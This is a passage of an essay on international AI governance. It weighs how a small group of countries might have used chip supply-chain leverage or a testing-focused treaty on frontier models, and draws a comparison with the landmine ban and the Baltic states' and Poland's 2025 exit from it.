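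The group would also have had influence through the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japanese companies supply essential materials and equipment, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. These countries could in theory have sold only to buyers who accepted inspections, but they rely on the United States for their defence, and much of their equipment contains American technology that Washington can control. None is known to have considered using its position against American AI companies.

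A smaller treaty might have influenced outsiders in other ways. After the landmine ban, many countries that had not joined also stopped exporting mines, partly because the weapons had become disreputable. A recognised standard for testing frontier models could have had a similar effect on developers that wanted to look responsible. The treaty could also have provoked resistance. Vance had warned in Paris about foreign rules for American technology companies, and a treaty that imposed such rules without American consent would have been an obvious target.

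Landmines also differ from frontier AI in that a country makes its people safer by clearing its own mines and laying no new ones, whatever other countries do. If Britain or Japan had stopped developing frontier models, its people would still have been exposed to any disaster caused by an American or Chinese model. For a small group of countries, a treaty on testing and information is therefore a much better choice than a treaty on limits.

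Even the landmine ban has turned out to depend on the powers that stayed outside it. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty. They had accepted the ban when they felt safe from Russia, which never joined.
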